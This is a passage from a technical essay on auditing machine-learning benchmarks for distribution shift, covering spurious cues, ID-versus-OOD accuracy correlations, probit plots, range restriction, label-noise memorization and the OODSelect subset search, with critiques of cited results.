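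An editor can also leave traces in parts of the image that look unchanged. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026), a benchmark of replaced backgrounds, warns that a forgery detector can appear accurate by reacting to the processing instead of the new background. A classifier might do the same. To measure this effect, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) ran 500 photographs through an editor twice, once to remove an object and once with instructions to change nothing. Removing the object shifted the model's answer probabilities by about 0.06 more than the no-change edit did, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large a difference to be chance. The no-change edit is the generative counterpart of pasting on a background of the right class. It is an imperfect control because an editor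 told to change nothing never has to fill a hole. Removing an irrelevant object of similar size would be a stricter control.

*Beyond Target Scores* (2026) cautions that even a clean edit to how fluid around the lungs looks in an X-ray isn't the same as a change in the patient's disease, and that the edited image may show a combination of findings that no real patient has. Selecting real images avoids this problem where enough of them exist. Kina and Petersen's test sets each contained 100 unedited X-rays, balanced across the four combinations of drain and collapsed lung. With only 25 X-rays per group, however, accuracy estimates are imprecise, and the standard error at 70% accuracy is 9 percentage points.

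The table combines the tests. "Neutralizing" means making the cue uninformative in the test inputs, with a control for the effects of editing.

| Cue-only model on the test data | Ordinary model on the test data | Effect of neutralizing the cue on the ordinary model | What this implies about the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below core-only | Below core-only | Accuracy rises | The split penalizes reliance on this cue. |
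| Far below core-only | Level with core-only | Little change | The ordinary model makes little harmful use of the cue, so the split has no reliance to expose. |
| Close to core-only or above it | Level with core-only or above it | Accuracy falls or barely changes | The split can't penalize reliance and may reward it. |
| Far below core-only | Below core-only | Little change | Another cause is likely, such as faulty edits, a different cue or an unfair advantage for the core-only model. |
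| At chance, and also at chance on held-out training data | Any result | Little change | The split doesn't test this cue in the form the cue-only model received. Cues that need the whole input remain possible. |
| Well above chance, with no core-only model available, as in NLI | High, but lower when edits change the label and keep the cue | Not tested | The original test set rewards the cue. The edited set may penalize it, if people do equally well on both. |
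| Any result, with core-only near chance | Any result | Any result | No conclusion is possible until the auditor finds out whether the core features changed or the core-only model is faulty. |

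## Comparing ID and OOD accuracy across many models

Auditors can use reference models and edited inputs only to test cues that have already been identified. When the misleading cue isn't obvious, as in VLCS, they can train many models on the same data and check whether models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. If those models have lower OOD accuracy, they have probably learned something that doesn't work on the OOD data. If the two accuracies rise together, the split may not penalize models for relying on anything that ordinary training encourages.

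### Making the plot

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared ID and OOD accuracy on a large scale. They trained models on one distribution, varying the architecture, optimizer, random seed and amount of data. They then plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on held-out ID data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on OOD data on the vertical axis.

Before plotting, Miller and colleagues applied the *probit transform* to both accuracies. It replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the value below which a share $a$ of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 98% to 99%, which halves a model's errors, is about eleven times as long on the probit scale as the step from 50% to 51%, which hardly changes them. Raw accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the relation between two raw accuracies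 often has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues found that the probit scale made their lines much straighter. Accuracies of exactly 0% or 100% become infinite, so the auditor has to clip them first.

The auditor then fits a line and reports the correlation $R$ with an interval. Estimates of $R$ have a skewed distribution when $R$ is near 1, so the usual *Fisher interval* transforms $R$, adds the margin and transforms back. For $N$ models, the 95% interval is

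$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}R\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right).$$

With $R=0.90$ and 30 models, this gives 0.80 to 0.95.

The formula assumes that the models are independent, which they rarely are. An auditor might have 2,000 models that are checkpoints and reruns of ten architectures. For $R=0.89$, the formula gives an interval of 0.88 to 0.90 with 2,000 independent models and 0.59 to 0.97 with ten. The appropriate interval lies somewhere between these two. Resampling whole architecture families instead of single models estimates the uncertainty better.

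In their study of aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon17. This rule guards against an unstable estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the models are varied, because adding another near-copy of a network to a large set also changes the correlation very little.

### Rising and falling lines

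Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that, on many pairs of datasets, OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy forms nearly a straight line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later re-creation of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variance in OOD accuracy. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as modern networks. Stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

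They also offered a simple theory of why such lines appear. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the $d$ input features are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The new distribution multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and it adds to the mean a step of size $\beta$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier, it then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

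$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and 100,000 features, a model with 95% ID accuracy should have about 87.5% OOD accuracy. With 95% probability, the deviation from the line is at most 0.004 on the probit scale.

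The theorem assumes that the random direction is independent of the models. With so many features, such a direction is almost perpendicular to whatever a model has learned to use, so the shift affects all models alike. Reversing a spurious cue, by contrast, moves the data along a direction the models learned to use in training. The theory therefore gives some reason to suspect that when OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along a tight line, the benchmark's shift does not change the cues the models rely on.

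Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals, was one of the exceptions Miller and colleagues found. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) found more exceptions in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. For some pairs, the plotted accuracies formed a rising line. Others showed a vertical line, where models with nearly the same ID accuracy differed in OOD accuracy, a horizontal line, where every model did badly OOD, or a shapeless cloud. They never saw a falling line, and concluded that maximizing ID accuracy was still a good way to maximize OOD accuracy.

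Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and argued that earlier studies had missed them by choosing too narrow a range of models. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on Camelyon17 for one to ten epochs with ten seeds each. Within most of the ten networks, longer training went with higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The changes in ID accuracy were small, so some of the trends were visible only on enlarged plots.

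To get a wider range of models, they trained 24 last layers at once with an extra penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla g_i(x)\cdot\nabla g_j(x),$$

where $\nabla g_i(x)$ is the gradient of classifier $i$'s largest output with respect to the frozen features. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have similar gradients and incur a larger penalty, so each one tends to use different features. With these classifiers added, the falling trend was obvious, often next to a rising one. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot, the trend disappeared and a vertical line took its place.

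They also found inverse patterns, to differing degrees, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, the epoch with the best ID accuracy was generally not the one with the best OOD accuracy. They used no diversity penalty there, so the objection that nobody would train models the way they did on Camelyon17 doesn't apply. But many of the points are successive epochs of the same runs, so there are far fewer independent observations than points.

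In a study of aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 944 models on Camelyon17 and found a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Researchers have now reported a rising line, a falling line, a vertical line and a wide scatter for this same dataset. The hospitals and images explain little of this variation, so most of it must come from which models each plot included.

### From a rising line to a misspecified split

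In their paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues expect no strong positive linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on a well-specified split. Comparing two models shows why. The best predictor on the training pool, $f_P$, is at least as accurate ID as the best core-only predictor, $f_{\text{core}}$, but on a well-specified split it is less accurate OOD. If OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy, no rising line can pass exactly through both models' points.

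Real points never lie exactly on a line. The definition of the property that Salaudeen and colleagues use in the aggregation study, which they take from Miller and colleagues, allows for this with a tolerance $\epsilon$. For every model $f$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon.$$

If $a$ is positive, $f_P$ can be worse than $f_{\text{core}}$ by as much as $2\epsilon/a$ on the OOD probit scale without breaking this condition. The condition therefore allows little harmful reliance if the line is very tight and a lot if it is loose.

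According to Stanford HAI, the paper on misspecified benchmarks applied this reasoning to image datasets from the DomainBed and WILDS benchmark suites and to Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. It classified many of the image datasets as misspecified because ID and OOD accuracy rose together.

The table lists correlations for individual datasets, with $R$ calculated from $R^2$ for Miller and colleagues' results. The last column shows how much OOD accuracy would typically vary among models with the same ID accuracy. This rough estimate assumes that OOD accuracy is near 80%, where one probit corresponds to about 28 percentage points, and that the standard deviation across models is 0.5 on the OOD probit scale. The typical variation is then $0.5\sqrt{1-R^2}$ probits.

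| Dataset and models | Study | Number of models | $R$ | Typical variation OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | Miller and colleagues | 219 | 0.998 | 0.9 points |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Miller and colleagues | 162 | 0.99 | 1.8 points |
| iWildCam (camera traps), pretrained | Miller and colleagues | 66 | 0.94 | 4.8 points |
| Terra Incognita | Salaudeen and colleagues | 2,980 | 0.89 | 6.4 points |
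| Chest X-rays | Salaudeen and colleagues | 1,800 | 0.86 | 7.1 points |
| PACS | Salaudeen and colleagues | 2,804 | 0.81 | 8.2 points |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | Miller and colleagues | 63 | 0.73 | 9.5 points |

All of these have correlations above 0.3, the aggregation study's threshold for accuracy on the line, but they are very different evidence. On ImageNet-V2, if the models varied much in their use of some cue, that cue can't have lowered their accuracy by more than a point or so. On PACS, a cue could easily have lowered accuracy by eight points without standing out from the scatter. The two-model argument therefore doesn't justify calling PACS misspecified on the basis of its 0.81 correlation.

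Suppose an auditor trains many models on the invented hospital A and tests them at hospital C, which is a well-specified split. Some models ignore the drain, some use it as fully as $f_P$ does, and the rest are evenly spread between the two. The models differ in general quality, with ID accuracies from about 59% to 88%. If lower quality shrinks a model's ID and OOD probits by the same factor, the correlation is about 0.96. Relying on the drain lowers OOD accuracy by eight points in the best models, but the models differ so much more in quality that the plot still looks like a clear case of accuracy on the line.

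The correlation can even be perfect on a well-specified split, if all the models rely on the cue equally. In the earlier example with two continuous features, the cue had strength $t=2$ in training and $m=0.5$ in the test data. Using it as the best training predictor does gave 81.4% OOD, against 84.1% for the core feature alone. Let a model give the cue $r$ times the weight of the core feature and add random noise of standard deviation $s$ to its score. Its two probits are then

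$$\frac{1+rt}{\sqrt{1+r^2+s^2}}\quad\text{(ID)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1+rm}{\sqrt{1+r^2+s^2}}\quad\text{(OOD)}.$$

If every model has $r=2$ and only the noise differs, each model's OOD probit is exactly 0.4 times its ID probit. The points form a rising line with $R=1$, even though relying on the cue lowers the best model's OOD accuracy. The plot can't show this drop because all the models on it rely on the cue equally.

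**A strong positive linear correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is evidence against a split only if the plotted models differ in how much they rely on the cue.** Varying the architecture doesn't ensure this. Teney and colleagues point out that even convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images quite differently, tend to fail in similar ways. An auditor can get more variety by keeping checkpoints from throughout training, adding models trained with group DRO or a diversity penalty, and including the core-only reference model.

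If someone has named a cue, the auditor can use edited inputs to measure each model's reliance on it and check directly how much that reliance varies across models. For backgrounds, the BG-gap is one such measure. The auditor can then compare models with similar ID accuracy. If the ones that rely more on the background have lower OOD accuracy, the split penalizes that reliance, whatever the overall correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. If reliance varies widely and OOD accuracy doesn't fall as reliance rises, that is much stronger evidence that the split is misspecified than the correlation alone.

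### Broken lines without a spurious feature

The lack of a strong rising line also doesn't show that a split is well-specified. Even if every well-specified split lacked such a line, a split could lack one for other reasons. In their 2024 workshop paper, Salaudeen and colleagues showed that benchmarks with a reversed correlation don't have a strong rising line, but they didn't show the converse. Stanford HAI's account of the audit blurs this distinction by describing benchmarks without accuracy on the line as well-specified. The audit's recommendation to prioritize such benchmarks is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but each benchmark still needs checking.

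Image noise can weaken the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, a line explained only 44% of the variance in OOD accuracy. A line explained 93% when they used noise with the same covariance as the images, so that neighboring pixels tended to change together. Neither kind of noise made any cue point to the wrong label. Their theory predicts the difference, because models trained on the same data can differ in how much they depend on directions in which the images vary little, and independent noise is disproportionately large in those directions.

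Mislabeled training data may be a more common cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that train until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. To fit a mislabeled example, a network has to use some peculiarity of that example. In their linear theory, these peculiarities are *nuisance features*, which are unrelated to the label, and memorizing wrong labels puts weight on many of them. This may do little harm on ID data, but a shift that moves many of these features in an unfavorable direction can change the model's answers.

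Their theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of an error. Suppose a linear model has weights on $k$ nuisance features, each between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift moves these features against the model by $\gamma$ on average, with random variation $\sigma$, and no example gets a score above $C$. If $C\le\tau\gamma k$, the shift pushes an example that the model had classified as positive across the boundary with probability at least

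$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=10$, the bound is 12% for 25 nuisance features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100. More training data can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of labeling errors, a larger dataset has more wrong labels to memorize. In the synthetic experiments, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

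This result depends heavily on the assumption that the shift moves features against the model. In Miller and colleagues' theory, a random shift has almost no tendency to do this when there are many features. Sanyal and colleagues reply that a slight misalignment is enough, which is true if the model uses enough nuisance features. The bound also covers only examples classified as positive. The same shift pushes negative examples further onto their own side, so overall accuracy depends on the mix of classes. The paper therefore extends the result to shifts with several components.

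The best predictor for the training *distribution* would ignore nuisance features, which look useful only because the training set is finite and mislabeled. In the theory, $f_P$ and $f_{\text{core}}$ are therefore the same, so the split is misspecified even if OOD accuracy falls steeply as ID accuracy rises across trained models.

The image experiments are less clear-cut because they also involve spurious correlations. On a version of Colored MNIST, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to memorization. But if a digit's color follows its corrupted label, as in the standard version of the dataset, extra label noise also makes shape less predictive of the label. Once shape agrees with the label less often than color does, the best predictor follows color. The split could therefore become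 well-specified as the noise increases, which would make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises, even without memorization.

Their satellite-image experiment handles this better. They trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world predicts what is in the image, and corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Among networks that did not, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size, the two rose together, though the relationship was weaker than among networks trained on clean labels. Memorization therefore seems to matter in addition to the regional cue. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the negative relationship did not appear on these image datasets without a spurious correlation, so only theory and synthetic data support the claim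 that label noise and nuisance features alone can produce it.

If OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises across models, an auditor can test whether memorized label errors contribute by relabeling a sample of the training data and by comparing networks that fit all the training labels with networks whose training stopped earlier. If the decline appears only among the networks that fit all the labels, memorized errors probably contribute to it.

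### Accuracy ranges, ceilings and floors

A correlation depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. Suppose the correlation over all models is $R$, and the auditor keeps only models whose ID probits have $u$ times the original standard deviation. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation becomes

$$R_u=\frac{uR}{\sqrt{1-R^2+u^2R^2}}.$$

Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The table starts from a correlation of 0.90 and gives Fisher intervals for 30 models.

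| Share of the ID spread kept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.86 |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| A tenth | 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.52 |

The relation between the two accuracies is the same in every row, but an auditor who kept only well-tuned models could see a tight line become an undetectable relation, and might wrongly conclude that the split had become a good test of reliance. The formula works the same way for negative correlations, so narrowing the range hides those too.

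The paper introducing Spawrious, a benchmark of AI-generated dog images with planted background cues, reports no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. It also reports that every method reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy. As Teney and colleagues point out, every method was tuned for ID accuracy, so the results could cover only a narrow range of it. On the probit scale, the distance from 98% to 99% is about 18% of the distance from 80% to 99%. Narrowing the range by that much would weaken a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.35, and one of −0.90 to about −0.35.

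Measurement error adds to the problem when accuracy is near 100%. At a true accuracy of 98.5%, a test set of 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.10 on the probit scale. Models spread evenly between 98% and 99% have a true standard deviation of only 0.08 on that scale, so most of the observed variation between them is noise. This noise alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.90 to about 0.55. With 10,000 test images, the observed correlation would be about 0.83.

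Wenzel and colleagues did not think a ceiling effect explained their vertical lines. If the ID test were too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the same networks should have had the highest OOD accuracy on every pair of datasets, but the order looked largely random. This is evidence against a single ranking of networks by quality, but it doesn't rule out that different cues matter on different datasets, which would also change the order.

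Models near chance can distort the correlation in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 competent models for a two-class task average 90% ID and 80% OOD. On the probit scale, both accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is −0.90. If the auditor adds five runs that learned nothing and score 50% on both, the correlation across all 25 models becomes about +0.91. The failed runs score so far below the rest on both axes that they determine the slope almost by themselves.

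A rank correlation is less sensitive to this. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the models, and in the same example it is close to zero. That would be a clear sign that the models do not follow a simple line. Salaudeen and colleagues made this check in the aggregation study and found that their conclusions did not change. An auditor should also report the correlation without the models near chance, and state the cutoff.

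If all the models are near chance OOD, the points form a horizontal line and the correlation is around zero. This doesn't show whether the models rely on spurious features, since they may have failed because the core features look completely different in the new environment. An auditor can check for this by testing whether the core-only reference model also fails.

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy may also be curved, as it is in the example with two continuous features when models have no added noise and the weight on the cue increases.

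| Weight on the cue relative to the core feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 81.4% |

A little reliance on the cue raises OOD accuracy because the weakened cue is still informative, but too much lowers it. Across these four models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the probit scale is only −0.17, even though their use of the cue fully determines their OOD accuracy. OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy until ID accuracy reaches 96%, then falls, so a study of models on only one side of that point would not show the reversal.

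Real plots sometimes have this shape. Teney and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found bell-shaped curves in published plots of fine-tuned networks, and a study of subgroups in which the relation changes from negative to positive at a certain point. On Camelyon17, they saw OOD accuracy rise with ID accuracy to a peak and then fall. The auditor should therefore look at the plot before quoting a correlation, and fit the two sides of a bend separately.

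On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and that the penalty on large weights during fine-tuning also seemed to affect the line. Pooling such groups can create or hide a trend, as it did with the ten networks in Teney and colleagues' experiment. It is safer to fit each group separately before deciding whether to pool them.

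### When the correlation is harmless

A rising line could also mean that the models rely on something other than the core features, and that it keeps working in the new environment. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues the view that a correlation that holds up in aggregate isn't spurious. Wenzel and colleagues made a more cautious claim, that they had observed no trade-off in which more accurate models overfitted to "spurious features" that fail to generalize.

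Their evidence is broad and comes from distribution shifts that researchers did not design to make models fail. A doctor choosing software for a new hospital wants to know how well it will work on that hospital's patients, and a benchmark where OOD accuracy rises closely with ID accuracy is good for predicting this. At hospital B, the model that uses the drain is more accurate, so penalizing it for relying on a spurious feature would lead to worse results there.

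However, the way Wenzel and colleagues chose their models made trade-offs harder to see. All their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and after an initial search they kept four combinations of learning rate and training length that included the best performers for each architecture. Both choices probably made the networks more alike in their reliance on spurious correlations. They also trained some networks on only 10 or 100 examples per class, which would have made the networks vary more in quality. As the hospital C example showed, when models differ little in reliance and a lot in quality, OOD accuracy tends to rise with ID accuracy whether or not reliance does harm.

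Salaudeen and colleagues mainly reply that natural test data can carry the same bias as the training data. If occupation and gender are associated in both sets of records, a recommendation system that relies on gender will still score well, and the people it serves badly will barely affect the average. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the benchmark is for. If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy across models, that can be good evidence that accuracy carries over to a new environment, but it may not show how much the models rely on the cue.

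The more environments an auditor has tested, the further a finding of "harmless" can extend beyond the test data. Using the drain raises accuracy by 3.2 points at hospitals like B and lowers it by 8.2 at hospitals like C, so it raises average accuracy as long as fewer than about 28% of hospitals are like C. If ten randomly chosen hospitals were all like B, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 26% of hospitals are like C, which is just below that threshold. With four hospitals the limit is 53%, and with one it is 95%. PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita each have four environments, and their standard splits hold out one at a time.

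## Searching a test set for examples where the trend reverses

Accuracy on a whole test set can rise with ID accuracy even when accuracy on part of the set falls. Suppose an auditor tests three models on 1,000 images from a new environment. Models with higher ID accuracy do better on 800 of the images and worse on the other 200.

| ID accuracy | Accuracy on the 800 | Accuracy on the 200 | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
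|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 60% | 74.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 96% | 25% | 81.8% |

Overall accuracy rises with ID accuracy because the group of 800 images has four times the weight of the group of 200. If the accuracies in each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise at every step as long as the second group made up less than about 29% of the test set. Someone choosing a model by overall OOD accuracy would pick the third model, which is wrong on three quarters of the 200 images.

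If the dataset records what sets the 200 images apart, a group table will show the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues designed OODSelect for datasets without such a record. It searches for the images using only the models' ID accuracies and a list of which images each model classified correctly.

### The search

The auditor trains $N$ models on the training pool, measures their accuracy on held-out ID data, and runs all of them on the $d$ images in the test set. The results go into a matrix $Z$ with one row per model and one column per image, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ is right about image $j$ and 0 otherwise. A *selection vector* $s$ has one entry per image: 1 if the image is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. On a subset of $S$ images, the accuracy of model $i$ is

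$$\mathrm{acc}_i(s)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{d}Z_{ij}\,s_j.$$

The goal is to find the $S$ images on which this accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy, with both on the probit scale. Nobody could try every subset, since there are more than $10^{1000}$ ways to choose 1,000 of Terra Incognita's 6,122 test images. OODSelect therefore lets each entry of $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimize

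$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_{j}s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the sum of the entries moves away from $S$. Without it, the search could reach a very low correlation by keeping only a few images.

A search through thousands of images can always find some on which a particular set of models happens to show a falling trend. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues randomly assign 60% of the models to the search, 20% to choosing the search settings, and 20% to computing the reported correlation. They repeat the search for many subset sizes, from 10 images to the full test set. They call a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 weak, and generally recommend using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

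### Results on seven test sets

The table gives the largest such subset among the sizes tested, with correlations from the paper's appendix. The two Camelyon17 rows show the same models tested on data from different hospitals. The last column gives the correlation on a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that the most models got wrong.

| Test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversing subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, most misclassified |
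|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
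| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The trend often reverses more sharply in smaller subsets. For 30,000 chest X-rays, the correlation is −0.99. Randomly selected subsets have roughly the same correlation as the full test set, except when they are very small, so size alone doesn't produce a reversal.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the images least like the training data, using distances computed by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. Ten PACS images chosen this way had a correlation of 0.52, while ten PACS images chosen by OODSelect had a correlation of −0.48. Salaudeen and colleagues compare the 0.52 with an OODSelect result of −0.92, but that result is for ten images from a different dataset, VLCS. The signs differ even when both methods are applied to PACS, so the images least like the training data don't seem to be the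 ones that reverse the trend.

The rank correlations support the paper's conclusions for the chest X-rays, which Salaudeen and colleagues use as their example, but not for every dataset. On PACS and at hospital 5, the subset's rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may have caused the negative value. By rank correlation, the largest subset that reverses the trend at hospital 5 has 15,000 images, or 10% of the test set instead of 41%.

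Some of the paper's reported numbers are also inconsistent. For the 55,000 chest X-rays, the correlation is −0.60 in a plot but −0.46 in the appendix, with an error of 0.14. Both values are negative, but the correlation changes quickly around this size, from −0.83 for 50,000 images to −0.02 for 60,000. For PACS, the correlation disappears at 60% of the test set according to the text, but at 750 images, or 19%, according to the appendix. The text also describes a notable negative correlation for 30% of Terra Incognita, but at the nearest size in the appendix, 1,750 images, the correlation is −0.26, which is weak by the paper's own standard. Before using a particular subset, an auditor should recompute its correlation from the released selections.

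The search can also miss reversals. At hospital 4, it found subsets of 1,000 and 5,000 images with correlations of −0.91 and −0.99, but the 2,500-image subset it found had a correlation of +0.07. A random half of the 5,000 images would almost certainly have had a more negative correlation. The optimization must have got stuck, a known risk because the objective has many local minima. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no reversing subset exists, and an auditor should rerun it from several starting points.

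### How to read the size of a subset

A reversing subset that covers 77% of a test set doesn't show that better models fail on most patients. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS news article about the study, quotes coauthor Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the range of subset sizes in the paper, but the sizes don't support a claim that strong.

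Leaving aside the probit transform, the trend on a subset is the average of the trends on its individual images:

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}(s)\big)=\frac1S\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{subset}}\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,Z_j\big).$$

Images with a strong falling trend can therefore outweigh images with no trend or a rising one. When the search has to fill a large subset, it adds more of these other images until the overall falling trend nearly disappears.

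In the example with 1,000 images, OODSelect could report a strongly reversing subset covering 75% of the test set, although the trend reverses on only 20% of the images. Suppose that every model is right about 400 of the 800 ordinary images. The three models must then score 56%, 80% and 92% on the other 400. On a subset of 750 images, made up of the 200 reversing images, the 400 easy ones and 150 of the remaining 400, the models score 80.5%, 80.0% and 78.4%. The correlation between these scores and ID accuracy is about −0.95 on the probit scale.

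The example also shows that a strong correlation can go with a small effect, because correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. The third model is the worst of the three on these 750 images, but only by about two points. An auditor should also report the slope, or the average accuracy on the subset for the top third and the bottom third of models ranked by ID accuracy.

Accuracy on the whole test set limits how steeply accuracy on the selected films can fall. If average accuracy on all 71,433 chest X-rays is higher for better models, then the gain on the 16,433 excluded films must outweigh the loss on the 55,000 selected ones. A gain of 40 points on the excluded films would allow a loss of at most 12 points on the selected films. At a correlation of −0.46, the model with the highest ID accuracy also needn't rank near the bottom on the selected films.

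### New models, but the same images

Salaudeen and colleagues show that the reversal extends beyond the models used in the search by testing the subset on other models. They also assigned whole families of architectures to either the search or the final test. For example, the search might use ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and the final test only vision transformers. The correlation changed in strength but the conclusion stayed the same, at least on the chest X-rays, where the reversal is strongest.

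However, the search and the final test use the same images. A selection vector has one entry for each image it was fitted to, so it can't be used to classify new images. Results on the held-out models therefore confirm that better models tend to get these particular images wrong, but not that the images have anything in common or that images from new patients will include more like them.

Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search separately for each subset size and found that subsets of neighboring sizes shared more images than random selections would. They offer this overlap as evidence of consistency, but one would expect it even if the images were an arbitrary list. Each image has its own trend across the same models, and every search tends to select the images whose trends fall most.

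Reversing images also occur in test sets drawn from the same environment as the training data. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) had already studied how the chance of classifying a single image correctly changes as a network's overall accuracy improves. The chance rises for many images but falls for some over part of the range, and the paper found such images in ImageNet's own validation set as well as in OOD collections. In one example, an image labeled "Dalmatian" also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate networks recognize the ball, and this draws them away from the label. These networks have learned more about soccer balls, and their mistake arises because the image shows two things but has only one label.

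As a control, an auditor can run the same search on held-out ID images, which takes little extra work. The ID accuracies should come from other ID images. The search may well find a reversing subset there too, even when the models rely on a spurious feature, because training data usually contain some examples that conflict with the cue. In the invented hospital example, such examples make up 15% of the X-rays at hospital A and 55% at hospital C. If the largest reversing subset covers a much bigger share of the OOD images than of the ID images, the cue's relation to the label has probably changed. If the shares are similar, the reversal has little to do with the new environment.

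The auditor should also compare the labels inside and outside the subset. Models can differ in how readily they report a finding, and those that report more findings will do worse on normal films. A search could pick up this difference and return mostly normal films. In the chest X-ray subset, 39% of the films are labeled "No Finding", against 38% overall, so this difference doesn't explain the reversed trend there.

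### Wrong labels can reverse a trend

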